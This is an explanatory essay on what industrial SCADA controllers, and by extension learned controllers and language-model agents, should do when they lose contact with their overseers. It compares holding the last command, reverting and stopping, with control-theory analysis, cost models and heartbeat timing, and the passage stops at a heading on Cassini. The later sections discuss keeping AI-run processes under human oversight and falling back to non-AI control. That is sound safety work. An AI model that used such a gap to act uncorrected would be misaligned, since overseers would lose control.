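# Should a Learned Controller Keep Following Its Last Command When It Loses Contact with Its Overseers?

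## SCADA, learned controllers and the three responses to a lost link

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is a method of running equipment spread over a wide area from one control room. Water companies, pipeline operators, electricity utilities and railways use it. Operators read measurements from distant sites and send commands back by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and a small computer at each site works the pumps, valves or switches. The link sometimes fails, so engineers have to decide in advance what the site computer will do when this happens. In most SCADA systems, it continues to follow the last command it received. Designers of AI systems often have the system stop or wait for a person instead.

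Suppose a pumping station fills a water tank above a town, and an operator in the control room has set the target level to 4 metres. Then the station's radio fails, and the operator can no longer see the level or change the target. The pumps still speed up and slow down as the town draws water, and the level stays near 4 metres until a technician repairs the radio.

### Why the station carries on

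The explanation lies in how SCADA divides the work between a control centre and field sites. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the typical layout. "Operational technology" means computers that monitor or drive physical equipment. The control centre has a server and the operators' screens. Each field site has a remote terminal unit (RTU) or a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer connected to the site's own sensors and to its actuators, the valves, motors and breakers that do the physical work. The supervisory link connects the centre to each site. The server uses it to poll the site at a fixed interval, 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and to send a new setpoint when the operators want one.

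A setpoint is the target value for whatever the site controls, here the 4 metres. The Department of the Army's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Systems* (2006), an engineering manual whose account of the basics has aged well, has the standard description of the feedback loop around it. A sensor measures the level. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get an error, computes a correction from the error, and passes the correction to the pump motor. Many controllers use this formula:

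u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e(t) dt + K_D · de(t)/dt, where e(t) = r − y(t)

Here r is the setpoint, y the measured level, e the error and u the pump speed. The three K's are constants that an engineer tunes when commissioning the station. The proportional term corrects more strongly the further the water is from 4 metres. On its own, it would leave the level slightly off target permanently, because it makes no correction without an error. The integral term removes that offset by accumulating past error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. A simpler station may just start a pump at 3.8 metres and stop it at 4.2.

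Only the value of r in the formula comes over the radio. The PLC keeps r and its own program in memory, reads y from a sensor a few metres away and computes u itself, many times between two messages from the control room. When the radio link fails, r keeps its last value and the PLC continues to compute u as before. The Department of the Army lists the ability of each controller to function on its own after losing the central one among the reliability advantages of putting controllers on site. Such a station therefore holds its last command unless someone has programmed it to do something else.

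The last command may be a direct order, such as "run pump 2", rather than a setpoint. Some systems also let the central computer drive a local controller's outputs directly. The Department of the Army treats that as a threat to reliability, because one software fault at the centre can then affect many local controllers. Holding a direct order can cause an accident that holding a setpoint would prevent. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and a rim at 5 metres, the water is at 4 metres, and the last order before the failure was to pump 100 cubic metres an hour. If the town's demand falls overnight to 60, the surplus of 40 raises the water by 0.4 metres an hour, and the tank overflows after two and a half hours. A station holding a setpoint of 4 metres would have slowed its pump. Under the direct order, only local protection could prevent the overflow. Engineers use that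 term for on-site devices that trip equipment at a dangerous limit without needing the link, in this case a float switch near the rim.

### Hold, revert and stop are settings

An engineer who plans for a lost link can choose from three responses. The controller can hold, which means it keeps acting on the last command it received. It can revert to a default command stored in advance; the pumping station, for example, might lower its target to 3.5 metres, which leaves more room below the rim. Or it can stop the activity, either at once or after a planned manoeuvre, such as slowing the pumps gradually to avoid a pressure surge in the pipe. The trigger is usually a watchdog timer, which runs out when a regular "heartbeat" signal fails to arrive. The engineer can also chain responses, for example by having the controller hold for ten minutes and then revert.

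SCADA does not inherently favour holding over the other two responses. Manufacturers of industrial equipment let the engineer choose. Rockwell Automation's *Configuration Tab 1756 Digital Output* covers modules that switch equipment on and off for a PLC, and the engineer sets how each output responds if the connection between PLC and module breaks. Schneider Electric's *Configuring the Fallback Behavior* describes a choice between keeping the current state and going to a stored value. ABB offers similar options on one series of industrial motor drives for a break in the fieldbus, the on-site network that carries start, stop and speed commands to the motor.

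| Equipment | Hold | Revert | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Automation output module | "Hold" | "On" | "Off" |
| Schneider Electric expansion module | "Maintain" | Fallback value 1 | Fallback value 0 (the default) |
| ABB motor drive | "Last speed" | "Speed ref safe", a stored speed | "Fault", which trips the drive |

The menu options do not always match the three words. "Off" may not stop the flow through a spring-loaded valve, because cutting the power may open it. An engineer who wants the flow to stop must then choose "On". The "last speed" option on the ABB drives holds the speed the motor was actually turning, not the last speed it was commanded to reach. The drive smooths this speed with a filter that has a time constant of 850 milliseconds, so a motor halfway through accelerating to 1,500 revolutions a minute would stay near the halfway speed. ABB prints a warning beside this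 option to make sure that continued operation is safe if communication breaks. If an engineer never opens Schneider Electric's menu, the outputs go to 0 by default when the link is lost.

Official standards also leave the decision with the owner. In its general catalogue of security controls, NIST includes loss of communications among the failures that call for fail-safe procedures. The possible steps it lists include doing nothing, re-establishing system settings and shutting processes down, which are close to holding, reverting and stopping. In its guide to operational technology, NIST adds that the organisation selects the failure state to suit the equipment's function and surroundings, and that being able to choose how the physical part fails distinguishes these systems from ordinary IT. In NIST's example, a valve that fails closed can be unsafe because closing it may deprive a system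 of cooling. NIST recommends fail-safe procedures for low-impact as well as high-impact systems, partly because the procedures document how the organisation chose each response. NIST began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), so the wording may change.

### Three failures that go by one name

Manuals use "communication failure" for several kinds of broken link, and the menus in the table mostly concern a different kind from the dead radio at the pumping station. The formula for the feedback loop shows the difference.

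If the supervisory link fails, r stays at its last value. The controller still reads the water level accurately and commands the pump, but the overseers can no longer see the site, change the target or call a halt.

If a sensor fails, y is wrong. If the level gauge jams at 3.9 metres, for example, y stays 0.1 metres below the setpoint whatever the true water level is. The integral term keeps growing, so the pump climbs to full speed and the tank overflows. Holding the setpoint doesn't help, because the setpoint was correct. But the radio still works, and an operator who notices the pump running at full speed while the reported level never changes can shut it down.

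If the path to an actuator fails, u no longer reaches the pump, even if the PLC is still measuring and computing correctly. The response then depends on the device at the far end of the broken connection, the output module or motor drive. Rockwell Automation's "Hold" applies here and freezes the output itself, with no feedback to correct it, as with the tank that overflowed in two and a half hours.

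"Hold on communication loss" can describe a station that keeps regulating its tank well or a pump stuck at one speed, and a good record with the first is no evidence for the second. The link and a sensor can also fail together, as when a storm takes out both the radio mast and the level gauge, and then the reading is false and nobody can tell. NIST recommends alternative communications paths for high-impact systems so that operators do not lose their view or control when one path fails.

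The dispute over AI systems that lose contact with people concerns the supervisory link. When this link is lost, the controller can still sense and act, but no overseer can correct it.

### Where the learned part sits

The formula above is fixed logic, meaning control rules that engineers wrote and can read line by line. Another example is a ladder program, the diagram of switches and relays that technicians commonly use to program a PLC. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. It may be a neural network that sets valve positions, or an agent built on a language model that operates software. The effect of a lost link depends heavily on whether the learned controller sends setpoints to fixed logic or replaces that logic in the field.

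In Google's data-centre cooling, the learned controller sits above the local control system. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to human operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, software in the cloud took a snapshot from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how possible actions would change energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and sent the best permitted one to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. Over nine months, the gain in cooling efficiency compared with the period before AI control rose from 12 percent to around 30 percent.

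Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the on-site rules that had run it before. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the plant among their eight safety mechanisms, but they do not describe what happens when it breaks. The layout suggests that holding and reverting would both leave fixed logic in charge, since the local system has the last settings it accepted, its own limits and a complete set of older rules. Holding may still work poorly when the weather changes, because a setting that suits a freezing night may not suit a mild afternoon. A Google operator told Gamble and Gao, with some surprise, that the AI had learned to exploit winter conditions by making colder water than normal.

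In January 2026, the trade publication Data Centre Magazine (2026) described the system in the present tense, credited it with a 40 percent cut in cooling energy, and contrasted its learned models with fixed rules. This is fair evidence that the cooling AI is still in use, but not of what happens when the cloud link drops. The contrast with fixed rules can also mislead, because the 2018 design kept those rules as a fallback.

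Governments now recommend much the same arrangement. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is non-binding advice from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. The agencies want fail-safe mechanisms that return any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control, and performance and safety thresholds below which a plant defaults to its non-AI systems. They want AI to fail without disrupting critical operations, and incident plans to cover how to bypass or replace it. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment where no human is in the loop, and to ask vendors whether a product can work without a continuous connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They also say that language models "almost certainly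 should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

This is sensible advice for a learned system that sits on top of traditional automation, but it depends on keeping that automation installed and maintained, and on having people who can still control the system manually. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill. Their triggers for falling back cover AI that breaks down or performs badly. A learned controller that works normally but has lost contact with its overseers would set off none of them, and the guidance has no separate rule for that case.

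That case arises when the learned controller is in the field, with human overseers above it. CISA and its partners report that some modern PLCs already run lightweight pre-trained models on site, for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state. Suppose a water company went further and gave a trained policy direct charge of the pumps. If the radio failed, the policy would be left running them on its own. A driverless taxi that loses contact with its remote staff is in the same position, as is a language-model agent halfway through a job when the person who assigned it goes offline. A controller can revert to fixed logic only if someone has kept that logic in place, and an agent that answers email or edits code has no older automation to fall back on.

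"The last command" is also less exact for a learned controller. The pumping station's last command is the number 4, and the formula determines how the controller uses it at any water level and any hour of the night. A trained policy takes the command as one input among many, and a language-model agent may have received it as a paragraph of English.

The first question, which applies to any controller, is when holding the last command is safer than stopping. Stopping can itself do great harm. NIST describes a hypothetical case in which the microwave network behind a power grid's SCADA system fails, a large generator goes offline because it can't be monitored or controlled, and a blackout spreads to refineries and water treatment. Some links are also cut deliberately, as attackers did at wind and solar farms in Poland. The second question is what changes when the controller is learned, and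 in particular which of the conditions that let engineers leave a pumping station running unattended on an old setpoint still apply when nobody wrote the rule the controller follows.

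## When holding the last command is safer than shutting down

An engineer who lets a pumping station hold a 4-metre target through a radio failure is betting that 4 metres will still be a sensible level when the radio comes back, and that the station can keep the water there without help. The bet is usually good in a plant that meets four conditions:

1. A local loop still corrects disturbances.
2. Local protection still trips the equipment at dangerous limits.
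3. The right setpoint changes slowly compared with the length of an outage.
4. The last command was within safe bounds when the overseer sent it.

The pumping station meets all four on an ordinary night. Other equipment has failed them, sometimes expensively.

### How each condition can fail

An electricity grid can respond to changes in demand through local control loops, without messages. Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018), in *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*, examined what would happen if a whole grid lost its communications at once. Most generators have a governor, which works like the cruise control in a car. When demand rises, the turbines slow down slightly. Each governor responds to the speed of its own turbine and, without needing a command, feeds in more fuel until generation matches demand again.

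The trade magazine Control Global describes a fired heater at a process plant whose controller stopped running its control calculations while the output cards that drove the fuel valves still had power. Engineers had set those cards to "hold last value" when communications ceased, so the valves stayed where they were. They let through enough fuel to overheat the furnace, and the heater needed extensive repairs. A correct temperature setpoint would not have helped, because the controller was no longer comparing it with the actual temperature.

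Australia's grid operator, AEMO, treats the loss of a measurement as much more urgent than the loss of a setpoint. Its *Communication System Failure Guidelines* (2020) cover power plants where a central controller reads a meter at the grid connection and sends targets to the generating units. If the controller loses its meter for more than 30 seconds, the plant must ramp down and shut down. If it loses the link through the substation that brings setpoints from outside control centres, the limit is 5 minutes. AEMO explains that the meter supplies feedback for the control loops, and that the plant may become unstable without it. A controller running on an old setpoint still has that feedback.

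If demand on the grid exceeds all available generation, the governors cannot stop the frequency from falling, and local protection takes over. Relays in the substations start to disconnect customers, typically when the frequency drops from its normal 60 hertz to 59.1, and they can disconnect up to a quarter of the load by 58.3 hertz. Each relay responds to the frequency at its own substation, so this also works without a communication link.

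Protection can fail if it depends on the same signal as the loop it guards. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), written for the laboratory's engineers, describes a heat exchanger whose temperature transmitter sends a stronger signal when the process is hotter. If the signal disappears, the controller responds as if the process were cold and adds heat. The high-temperature alarm uses the same signal, so it does not sound. An alarm for sudden signal loss would detect a cut wire but would miss a signal that fades gradually. The laboratory therefore recommends a second alarm circuit connected directly to the sensor.

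A trip can also protect one piece of equipment while harming the rest of the system. Some relays disconnect a transmission line when it carries far too much current, so that it doesn't sag into trees or buildings. But customers are still drawing power, so the current moves to other lines. If those are already overloaded, they may trip too and spread the blackout. Guttromson and colleagues suggest that operators should consider disabling these relay settings after a total loss of communications. For connected equipment, an engineer therefore has to check how a trip would affect the whole system before counting it as protection.

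A water tank easily meets the condition about slow change. The town's demand rises and falls all day, but the right level hardly moves because the tank absorbs those swings. The right output for a power station, however, can change within the hour. Guttromson and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified model of the grid in western North America at a peak load of 106 gigawatts. They varied the output of the power stations at random by up to 15 percent, as might happen if stations drifted away from a coordinated schedule, while keeping total generation equal to total load. This overloaded lines and raised the risk of cascading failure. The governors would not have corrected the problem because they respond to frequency, which was fine even though the power was coming from the wrong places.

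AEMO describes the same hazard for a single plant: if network conditions change during the failure, a plant still responding to the earlier conditions can make the problem worse. Guttromson and colleagues propose a form of reverting as the remedy. While the links still work, the grid's operators would keep sending out updated emergency schedules, so that each station always has a plan to switch to that may be only hours old, rather than a default that may date from the year the plant opened.

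None of this helps if the command was dangerous to begin with. Suppose an operator at the water company means to set a tank's target level to 4.5 metres but types 5.4, and the tank's rim is at 5 metres. With a working radio, the operator would see the level climbing past 4.5 and correct the target. If the radio fails a minute after the mistake, the loop will keep filling the tank until it overflows. A PLC that rejects any target above 4.6 metres would prevent this. Google's cooling system has a similar check on settings from the cloud.

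Temporary orders are harder to screen. Fully opening a drain to flush a pipe is safe for ten minutes but might empty the tank if left overnight. "Within safe bounds" has to mean safe for as long as the outage might last, unless the order has an expiry time. An engineer can check this and the other conditions in advance for fixed logic by reading the program and testing the trips, but this is harder with a learned controller.

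### Fail-safe practice in process plants

Process engineers disagree about what a valve should do when its signal disappears. LANL takes the traditional fail-safe approach. The engineer first works out the safe direction for the process, which for temperature and pressure is usually down, and then chooses equipment that moves the process in that direction when it loses electricity, compressed air or its control signal. On a heat exchanger, a steam valve should close and a refrigerant valve should open. LANL puts keeping the last valve position outside the scope of its guidance, so the document is not evidence against that option.

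Control Global's *Retaining robustness for Etherbus* mentions fuel gas valves that stayed open after their temperature controllers stopped getting updates. Incidents like this persuaded many plant owners to have every output go to its unpowered state.

A device's unpowered state can be more dangerous than its last commanded one. In *They'll Make a Better Software Fool*, Rezabek recalls watching two controllers lock up at a chemical plant. One of their loops controlled the acid concentration in the feed to a reactor that held many millions of dollars' worth of soft catalyst. If the acid valve had closed, the liquid would have thickened and might have crushed the catalyst. The valve stayed open at its last position, and the catalyst survived. Most valve positioners on the fieldbus that the plant used hold their last position by default, but an engineer can instead set a waiting time and a position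 for the valve to move to afterwards.

Control Global reports another case in which a specialist started a firmware update on an interface card without noticing that the card had no backup. The valves connected through it held their positions for the few minutes the card took to restart, and the loops then resumed where they had left off.

Ed Marszal, a consultant on industrial safety systems, told Control Global, "Personally, I would set all controllers to hold the last valid output value." His reason was that the plant would then shut down only when it actually needed to. The safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves, detects that need and shuts the plant down at dangerous limits. Marszal's advice therefore assumes good local protection, and at the plant with the fired heater nothing cut off the fuel in time.

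The magazine's columnist argued that unnecessary shutdowns create their own hazards. Sudden shutdowns and restarts put unusual stress on people and equipment, and the crew has had less practice with them. A plant that vents its steam system in midwinter may avoid lifting a safety valve but then need a week to thaw out.

Some evidence supports this argument. The US Chemical Safety Board cites an industry finding that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of the incidents at refineries happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. An engineer therefore can't treat a shutdown as free of risk, since the plant has to go through a startup to run again. The figures cover planned startups as well as those that follow a false alarm, so they don't measure the risk of a single unnecessary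 shutdown.

The columnist's other argument is weaker. When a valve freezes, the process may stay where it is, drift away from its danger limit or drift towards it, so holding arguably leads to a hazard in only a third of cases. That fraction comes from assuming the three outcomes are equally likely, not from measurement. It also ignores how bad the dangerous outcome might be, since one overheated furnace can outweigh many uneventful holds.

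All of these cases and recommendations concern signals inside the plant. LANL covers lost power, air and signals between instruments, and the heater and catalyst stories involve valves cut off from their controllers. When a supervisory link fails, only the setpoint freezes, and the loop keeps running. If Marszal is right that holding a valve in place is acceptable when a good safety system backs it up, holding a setpoint should be easier to accept. But staff on site may replace a dead controller within minutes, while a remote radio mast can stay broken for days, leaving more time for the right setpoint to change.

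### Holding an input compared with setting it to zero

Control theorists have studied the frozen actuator mathematically. In 2009, Schenato, in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two simplest rules for an actuator that fails to receive a message. His general model uses matrices, but the main results also appear in a system with a single number as its state:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

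Here x(k) is the deviation from the desired state at step k, and u(k) is the input that the actuator applies. If a is 1.2, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step without correction. A remote controller observes x(k) and sends the input L·x(k), where L is a fixed gain. Each message, or packet, is lost with probability ν, independently of the others. When a packet is lost, the actuator applies 0 under the zero-input rule and repeats the previous input under the hold-input rule.

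Suppose a is 1.2 and the deviation x is 10. The controller sends u = −12, which brings x to 1.2 × 10 − 12 = 0. If the next packet is lost, an actuator that zeroes its input leaves x at 0, but one that holds its last command applies −12 again, even though that command was right for only one step. This drives x to −12, and a second lost packet takes it to −26.4.

Schenato scored each rule by the expected total of W·x² + U·u² over all future steps, where W is the penalty for deviations and U is the penalty for using the actuator. He calculated the best gain L for each rule, so neither was scored with a gain tuned for the other.

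The case U = 0, where input is free, is simple enough to work out for zeroing. The best gain is −a, which removes the whole deviation as soon as a packet arrives. When a packet gets lost, x² grows by a factor of a². On average, then, x² changes by a factor of νa² per step. Starting from x = 1 with W = 1, the expected total is

1 + νa² + (νa²)² + … = 1 / (1 − νa²)

The sum is finite only if ν is below 1/a², the critical loss probability for a scalar system with a above 1. At a = 1.2 this is 1/1.44, or about 0.694. If the link loses a larger fraction of packets than that, no gain L can stabilise the system. The threshold is the same for holding, so in the scalar case the choice between the rules affects only how well the system performs while it is stable.

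Holding and zeroing can perform very differently. When input is free, the expected total for holding is (1 − ν²a²) / (1 − νa²)², which is 8.16 with half of the packets lost, compared with 3.57 for zeroing. The best gain for holding is also much weaker, −0.375 instead of −1.2, because the actuator may repeat any strong correction. The table below extends the comparison to other loss rates and to a high penalty on input (U = 10). I calculated the free-input figures from Schenato's formulas and the U = 10 figures by solving his equations numerically.

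| Packets lost | Zeroing, U = 0 | Holding, U = 0 | Zeroing, U = 10 | Holding, U = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 | 86 | 148 |

(Lower is better; a = 1.2 and W = 1 throughout.)

When input is not penalised, zeroing the input after a loss performs better than holding the last one, whatever the loss rate. When input is heavily penalised, holding performs better until losses approach the critical level. Schenato explains that a controller facing a high penalty makes small corrections that change little from one step to the next, so the last input is close to the one that was lost. Near the critical level, long runs of losses make even these small inputs overshoot. He concluded that neither rule is always better, even for such a simple system.

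Later work has not settled which rule is better. Li, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses*, state that holding is better in most cases, especially while a system is still moving towards its target. But their numerical example uses only the holding rule, so it doesn't test the claim. Schenato's results for free input are also a clear exception to it.

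*Stabilization of Infinite-Dimensional Systems under Quantization and Packet Loss* (Wakaiki, 2024) models a metal bar that a controller heats at one end and measures at the other. Wakaiki could guarantee stability at a higher rate of packet loss with zeroing (up to 18.4 percent) than with holding (up to 8.1 percent). However, the lost packets carry measurements, not commands, and the guarantees are conservative, so holding may tolerate losses above 8.1 percent.

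For a plant that settles by itself, the choice between holding the last command and setting it to zero may hardly matter. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) analysed a typical process-industry plant whose controller sometimes finishes its calculation too late. They computed upper bounds on how fast deviations can grow, where a bound below 1 means they die out. If the computer aborts late calculations and at most one in three is late, the bound is 0.971 for holding and 0.995 for zeroing. If at most one in four is late, zeroing has the lower bound, at 0.945 against 0.957 for holding. The order also depends on whether the computer aborts a late calculation or lets it finish. All these bounds are below 1, so the plant is stable in every case.

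Schenato's model leaves out something that most plants have, a constant load. He notes that the best input in his system eventually shrinks to zero, which makes zeroing reasonable. A pump that supplies a town never gets to rest like that. Consider a system with a steady inflow of 3 units per step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + 3

The controller balances the inflow with a steady input of u = −3. If five packets in a row are lost, holding continues to apply −3 and leaves x unchanged, while zeroing lets the inflow accumulate and raises x by 15. Holding works better here than in the example with −12 because the last input was part of a steady balance rather than a one-off correction. The same output card could therefore need different settings for a heater that is warming up and one that is keeping a furnace at temperature.

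Engineers often write these equations in terms of deviations from a normal operating point, in which case an input of "zero" puts the valve in its normal position. When a link is lost, that is closer to reverting than to stopping.

There are also rules between zeroing and holding. In *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo, 2025), the actuator multiplies its previous input by a factor φ between 0 and 1 each time a packet is lost, so φ = 0 is zeroing and φ = 1 is holding. With φ = 0.5, the deviation in the first example would go to −6 instead of −12, and five lost packets in the second would raise x by about 12 instead of 15. This compromise does better than the worse rule in each example, but not as well as the better one.

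Zacchia Lun and colleagues also drop Schenato's assumption that packets are lost independently, because real radio links have good and bad periods. They warn that assuming independence can lead to wrong conclusions about stability. This matters for a failed supervisory link, which is more like one very long run of losses than many short ones.

An actuator with some memory can do better than either rule. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), each packet contains a sequence of planned inputs, and the actuator works through the sequence when new packets fail to arrive. The plan would be −12 followed by zeros for the system with x = 10, and −3 at every step for the system with the steady inflow, so the actuator would apply the right inputs in both examples. If an outage outlasts the plan, the actuator holds the final input until a new packet arrives.

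All of this concerns held actuator inputs, and a held setpoint behaves differently. If the steady inflow rises from 3 to 4 during an outage, an actuator frozen at −3 lets x rise by 1 at every step. A controller on site that still measures x, and holds only its target, detects the rise and moves its input to −4. Schenato's results therefore apply to the fired heater and to pumps with a fixed order. They are no reason for a station that regulates its own tank to stop when its radio fails.

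### Choosing when to stop

Holding the last command gets riskier as the command ages, but stopping also has drawbacks. A simple model can illustrate how the losses from each balance. Its numbers are invented, and the model does not come from any of the published work.

Let t be the command age in hours. Holding costs a·t per hour, which starts at zero and rises steadily as the right setpoint moves away from the old one. (This a is not the growth factor in Schenato's model.) Stopping costs c per hour in lost service, plus a one-time restart cost F. Outages end at a constant rate μ, so the average outage lasts 1/μ hours and the chance that the link is still down after t hours is e^(−μt).

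Suppose the controller holds until age T and then stops until the link returns. The expected cost of an outage is

J(T) = ∫₀ᵀ a·t·e^(−μt) dt + e^(−μT) · (F + c/μ)

The integral is the cost of holding, weighted by the chance that the outage lasts that long. The second term is the chance that the controller has to stop at all, multiplied by the cost of doing so. That cost includes c/μ because an outage that ends at a constant rate has an average of 1/μ hours left, however long it has already lasted. Differentiating with respect to T gives

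dJ/dT = e^(−μT) · (aT − c − μF)

This is negative for small T and positive for large T, so the cost is lowest where the bracket is zero:

t* = (c + μF) / a

Holding the last command for one more minute avoids a minute of lost service and leaves a chance that the link will return, which would make the restart unnecessary. Just before t*, these benefits together still outweigh the small harm from another minute of drift, but after t* they no longer do.

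With a = 2, c = 4, F = 12 and an average outage of 4 hours, μ is 0.25 and t* is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 hours. Holding the last command for 3.5 hours and then stopping has an expected cost of about 18.7 per outage, compared with 28 for stopping immediately and 32 for holding indefinitely. Waiting does better than stopping immediately mainly because 58 percent of outages end within 3.5 hours and so require no restart.

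If the average outage lasts 40 hours instead of 4, the formula's t* falls to 2.15 hours, because the link is unlikely to return in time to avoid a restart. If the right setpoint drifts at a quarter of the speed, so that a is 0.5, t* rises to 14 hours. The values of c and F also vary widely between machines. They are high for a refinery in winter and for a vehicle that would have to stop in traffic, and close to zero for a machine that is only running a test.

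In the model, the harm from drift grows linearly, but in a real tank drift may do no harm for hours and then cause an overflow. In that case the controller should stop or change its target shortly before the water reaches the rim. The model also has outages ending at a constant rate, μ. If a link that has been down for a day is likely to stay down for another, μ falls with time and the controller should stop earlier. Finally, the model covers only one site. When a storm cuts the links to a hundred pumping stations and all of them stop, the harm to the town is much more than a hundred times the harm from one stopped station.

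The most serious omission is rare catastrophic harm. Suppose that each hour of holding carries a probability λ of a disaster with loss K, however old the command is. Holding then adds λK per hour to the expected loss, and the best time to stop, t*, becomes (c + μF − λK)/a. If K is 100,000 and λ is one in 100,000, holding adds 1 per hour and t* drops from 3.5 hours to 3. If λ is instead one in 10,000, holding adds 10 per hour, t* is negative, and the controller should stop at once.

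An engineer can't learn from experience which of these rates is right. A site whose link is down for 20 hours a year would have one such disaster every 500 years on average at the higher rate and every 5,000 years at the lower, so its record would look spotless either way. Stopping also has rare risks, such as a fire during restart, and an average figure for F can hide them in the same way. Independent local protection reduces λ directly, and engineers can test a float switch or a fuel cut-off without waiting for the link to fail.

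## Timers: detecting a lost link, limiting an old order, and reconnecting

A pumping station that holds its target through every outage doesn't need to detect that its radio has failed, but any other plan needs a clock. If the station is to hold for 3.5 hours and then stop, as in the cost model that gave t*, its controller has to record when the 3.5 hours began. Its engineer also has to decide what the station should do if the radio comes back after four hours.

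### Silence and heartbeats

Many operators send a command only when they want a change. An operator who sets a tank's target to 4 metres on Monday may send nothing more until Thursday. The station would also receive nothing if its radio mast fell over on Monday night, so a lack of commands doesn't show whether the link still works.

A heartbeat resolves this because the control room sends it at a fixed interval, even when it has no orders to give. Each heartbeat restarts the station's watchdog timer, and if the timer reaches zero, the controller treats the link as lost. Regular polling serves the same purpose, so a server that polls each site every 5 seconds, as in NIST's example, needs no separate heartbeat.

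The message has to change each time, because a faulty receiver can keep presenting the last message it got, and a watchdog that only checks for a "1" in the right place would then never expire. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of a standard for exchanging safety data between industrial machines, combines a timeout with sequence numbers, a check on the connection and a checksum for corrupted data. The receiver discards any message that fails a check. If errors become too frequent, it replaces the real values with fail-safe ones.

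A heartbeat also tests only the path it travels. If the station's receiver fails while its transmitter keeps working, the operators still see the water level on their screens and have no reason to suspect that their commands aren't arriving. The control room therefore needs a reply to each heartbeat.

Engineers must also choose which component produces the heartbeat. If a communications card in the control room generates it, it will continue after the server behind the card has crashed. The spacecraft in Harvey (2004) monitors heartbeats from its processors, because these show that the processors themselves are working. Even a heartbeat from the operators' software doesn't show that an operator is free to respond, and an attacker may be able to forge the signal.

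### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Even a working radio link loses some messages, so engineers usually make a watchdog count several misses in a row before responding. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) call this kind of counter a persistence filter. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, explains that it keeps brief disturbances from triggering a response.

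Suppose the control room sends one heartbeat a second and the link loses a fraction p of them, each independently of the others. A false alarm after k misses needs one heartbeat that arrives, followed by k that don't. The probability of that sequence starting at any given second is (1 − p)·p^k. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms per year is

N = 31,536,000 · (1 − p) · p^k

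At a loss rate of 1 percent, a three-miss timeout gives about 31 false alarms a year. A five-miss timeout gives about one every 300 years, but it reacts two seconds later. The table repeats the calculation for loss rates of 2 and 10 percent, which *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) used to simulate normal and degraded Wi-Fi when training control policies.

| Heartbeats lost | Three misses | Four misses | Five misses |
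|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 a year | 1 in 3 years | 1 in 320 years |
| 2% | 247 a year | 5 a year | 1 in 10 years |
| 10% | 28,000 a year | 2,800 a year | 280 a year |

Waiting two more seconds matters little at the pumping station. A pump that delivers 100 cubic metres an hour adds 56 litres in that time, which raises the water in the tank by about half a millimetre. The delay matters more for a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour, which travels 28 metres. False alarms also increase with the number of sites. A company with 500 stations and a 1 percent loss rate would get 43 a day with the three-miss timeout, and its operators would soon learn to ignore them. With a five-miss timeout, it would get three every two years.

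These figures depend on the losses being independent, and real losses often come in bursts. A passing truck blocks the signal for ten seconds, or a nearby transmitter drowns it out. Suppose the link still loses 1 percent of heartbeats on average, but after one loss the next heartbeat has a 90 percent chance of failing too. A burst then starts about once every 1,000 seconds and lasts ten heartbeats on average. The chance that a burst reaches k misses is 0.9^(k−1), so the yearly number of false alarms is

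N = 31,536 · 0.9^(k−1)

Waiting for three misses now gives about 25,500 false alarms a year, and waiting for five gives about 20,700. The two extra seconds reduce the number by less than a fifth, compared with a factor of 10,000 when losses were independent. The engineer would have to wait for 67 misses to get back to roughly 30 false alarms a year, and about two and a half minutes to get back to one in 300 years.

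An average loss rate is therefore not enough to set a timeout. The engineer also needs a record of how long the link's gaps last, preferably over a full year to cover storms and foliage. Simulations can fail to reproduce long gaps. The simulated network in Purves and Liò's experiments drops each packet independently. It can also use delays recorded on real Wi-Fi, but it samples them at random, which breaks up any run of long delays.

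The engineer can reduce the trade-off by giving each response its own timeout, with longer timeouts for responses that do more harm when the alarm is false. Switching to a backup radio has almost no downside, so the station can do it after three seconds, even if most switches turn out to be unnecessary. It might alert a technician after a minute, lower its target after ten minutes, and stop only after several hours.

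### Orders that expire

A watchdog detects a lost link, but an order can also become outdated while the link is working, if the operator who gave it has forgotten about it. Overseers can guard against both problems by giving the order itself a limit in time or space and specifying what the controller should do when it reaches that limit. This is a middle course between following the order indefinitely and stopping as soon as contact is lost. Spacecraft, solar inverters, trains and weapons all use some version of it.

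### Cassini's command-loss timer

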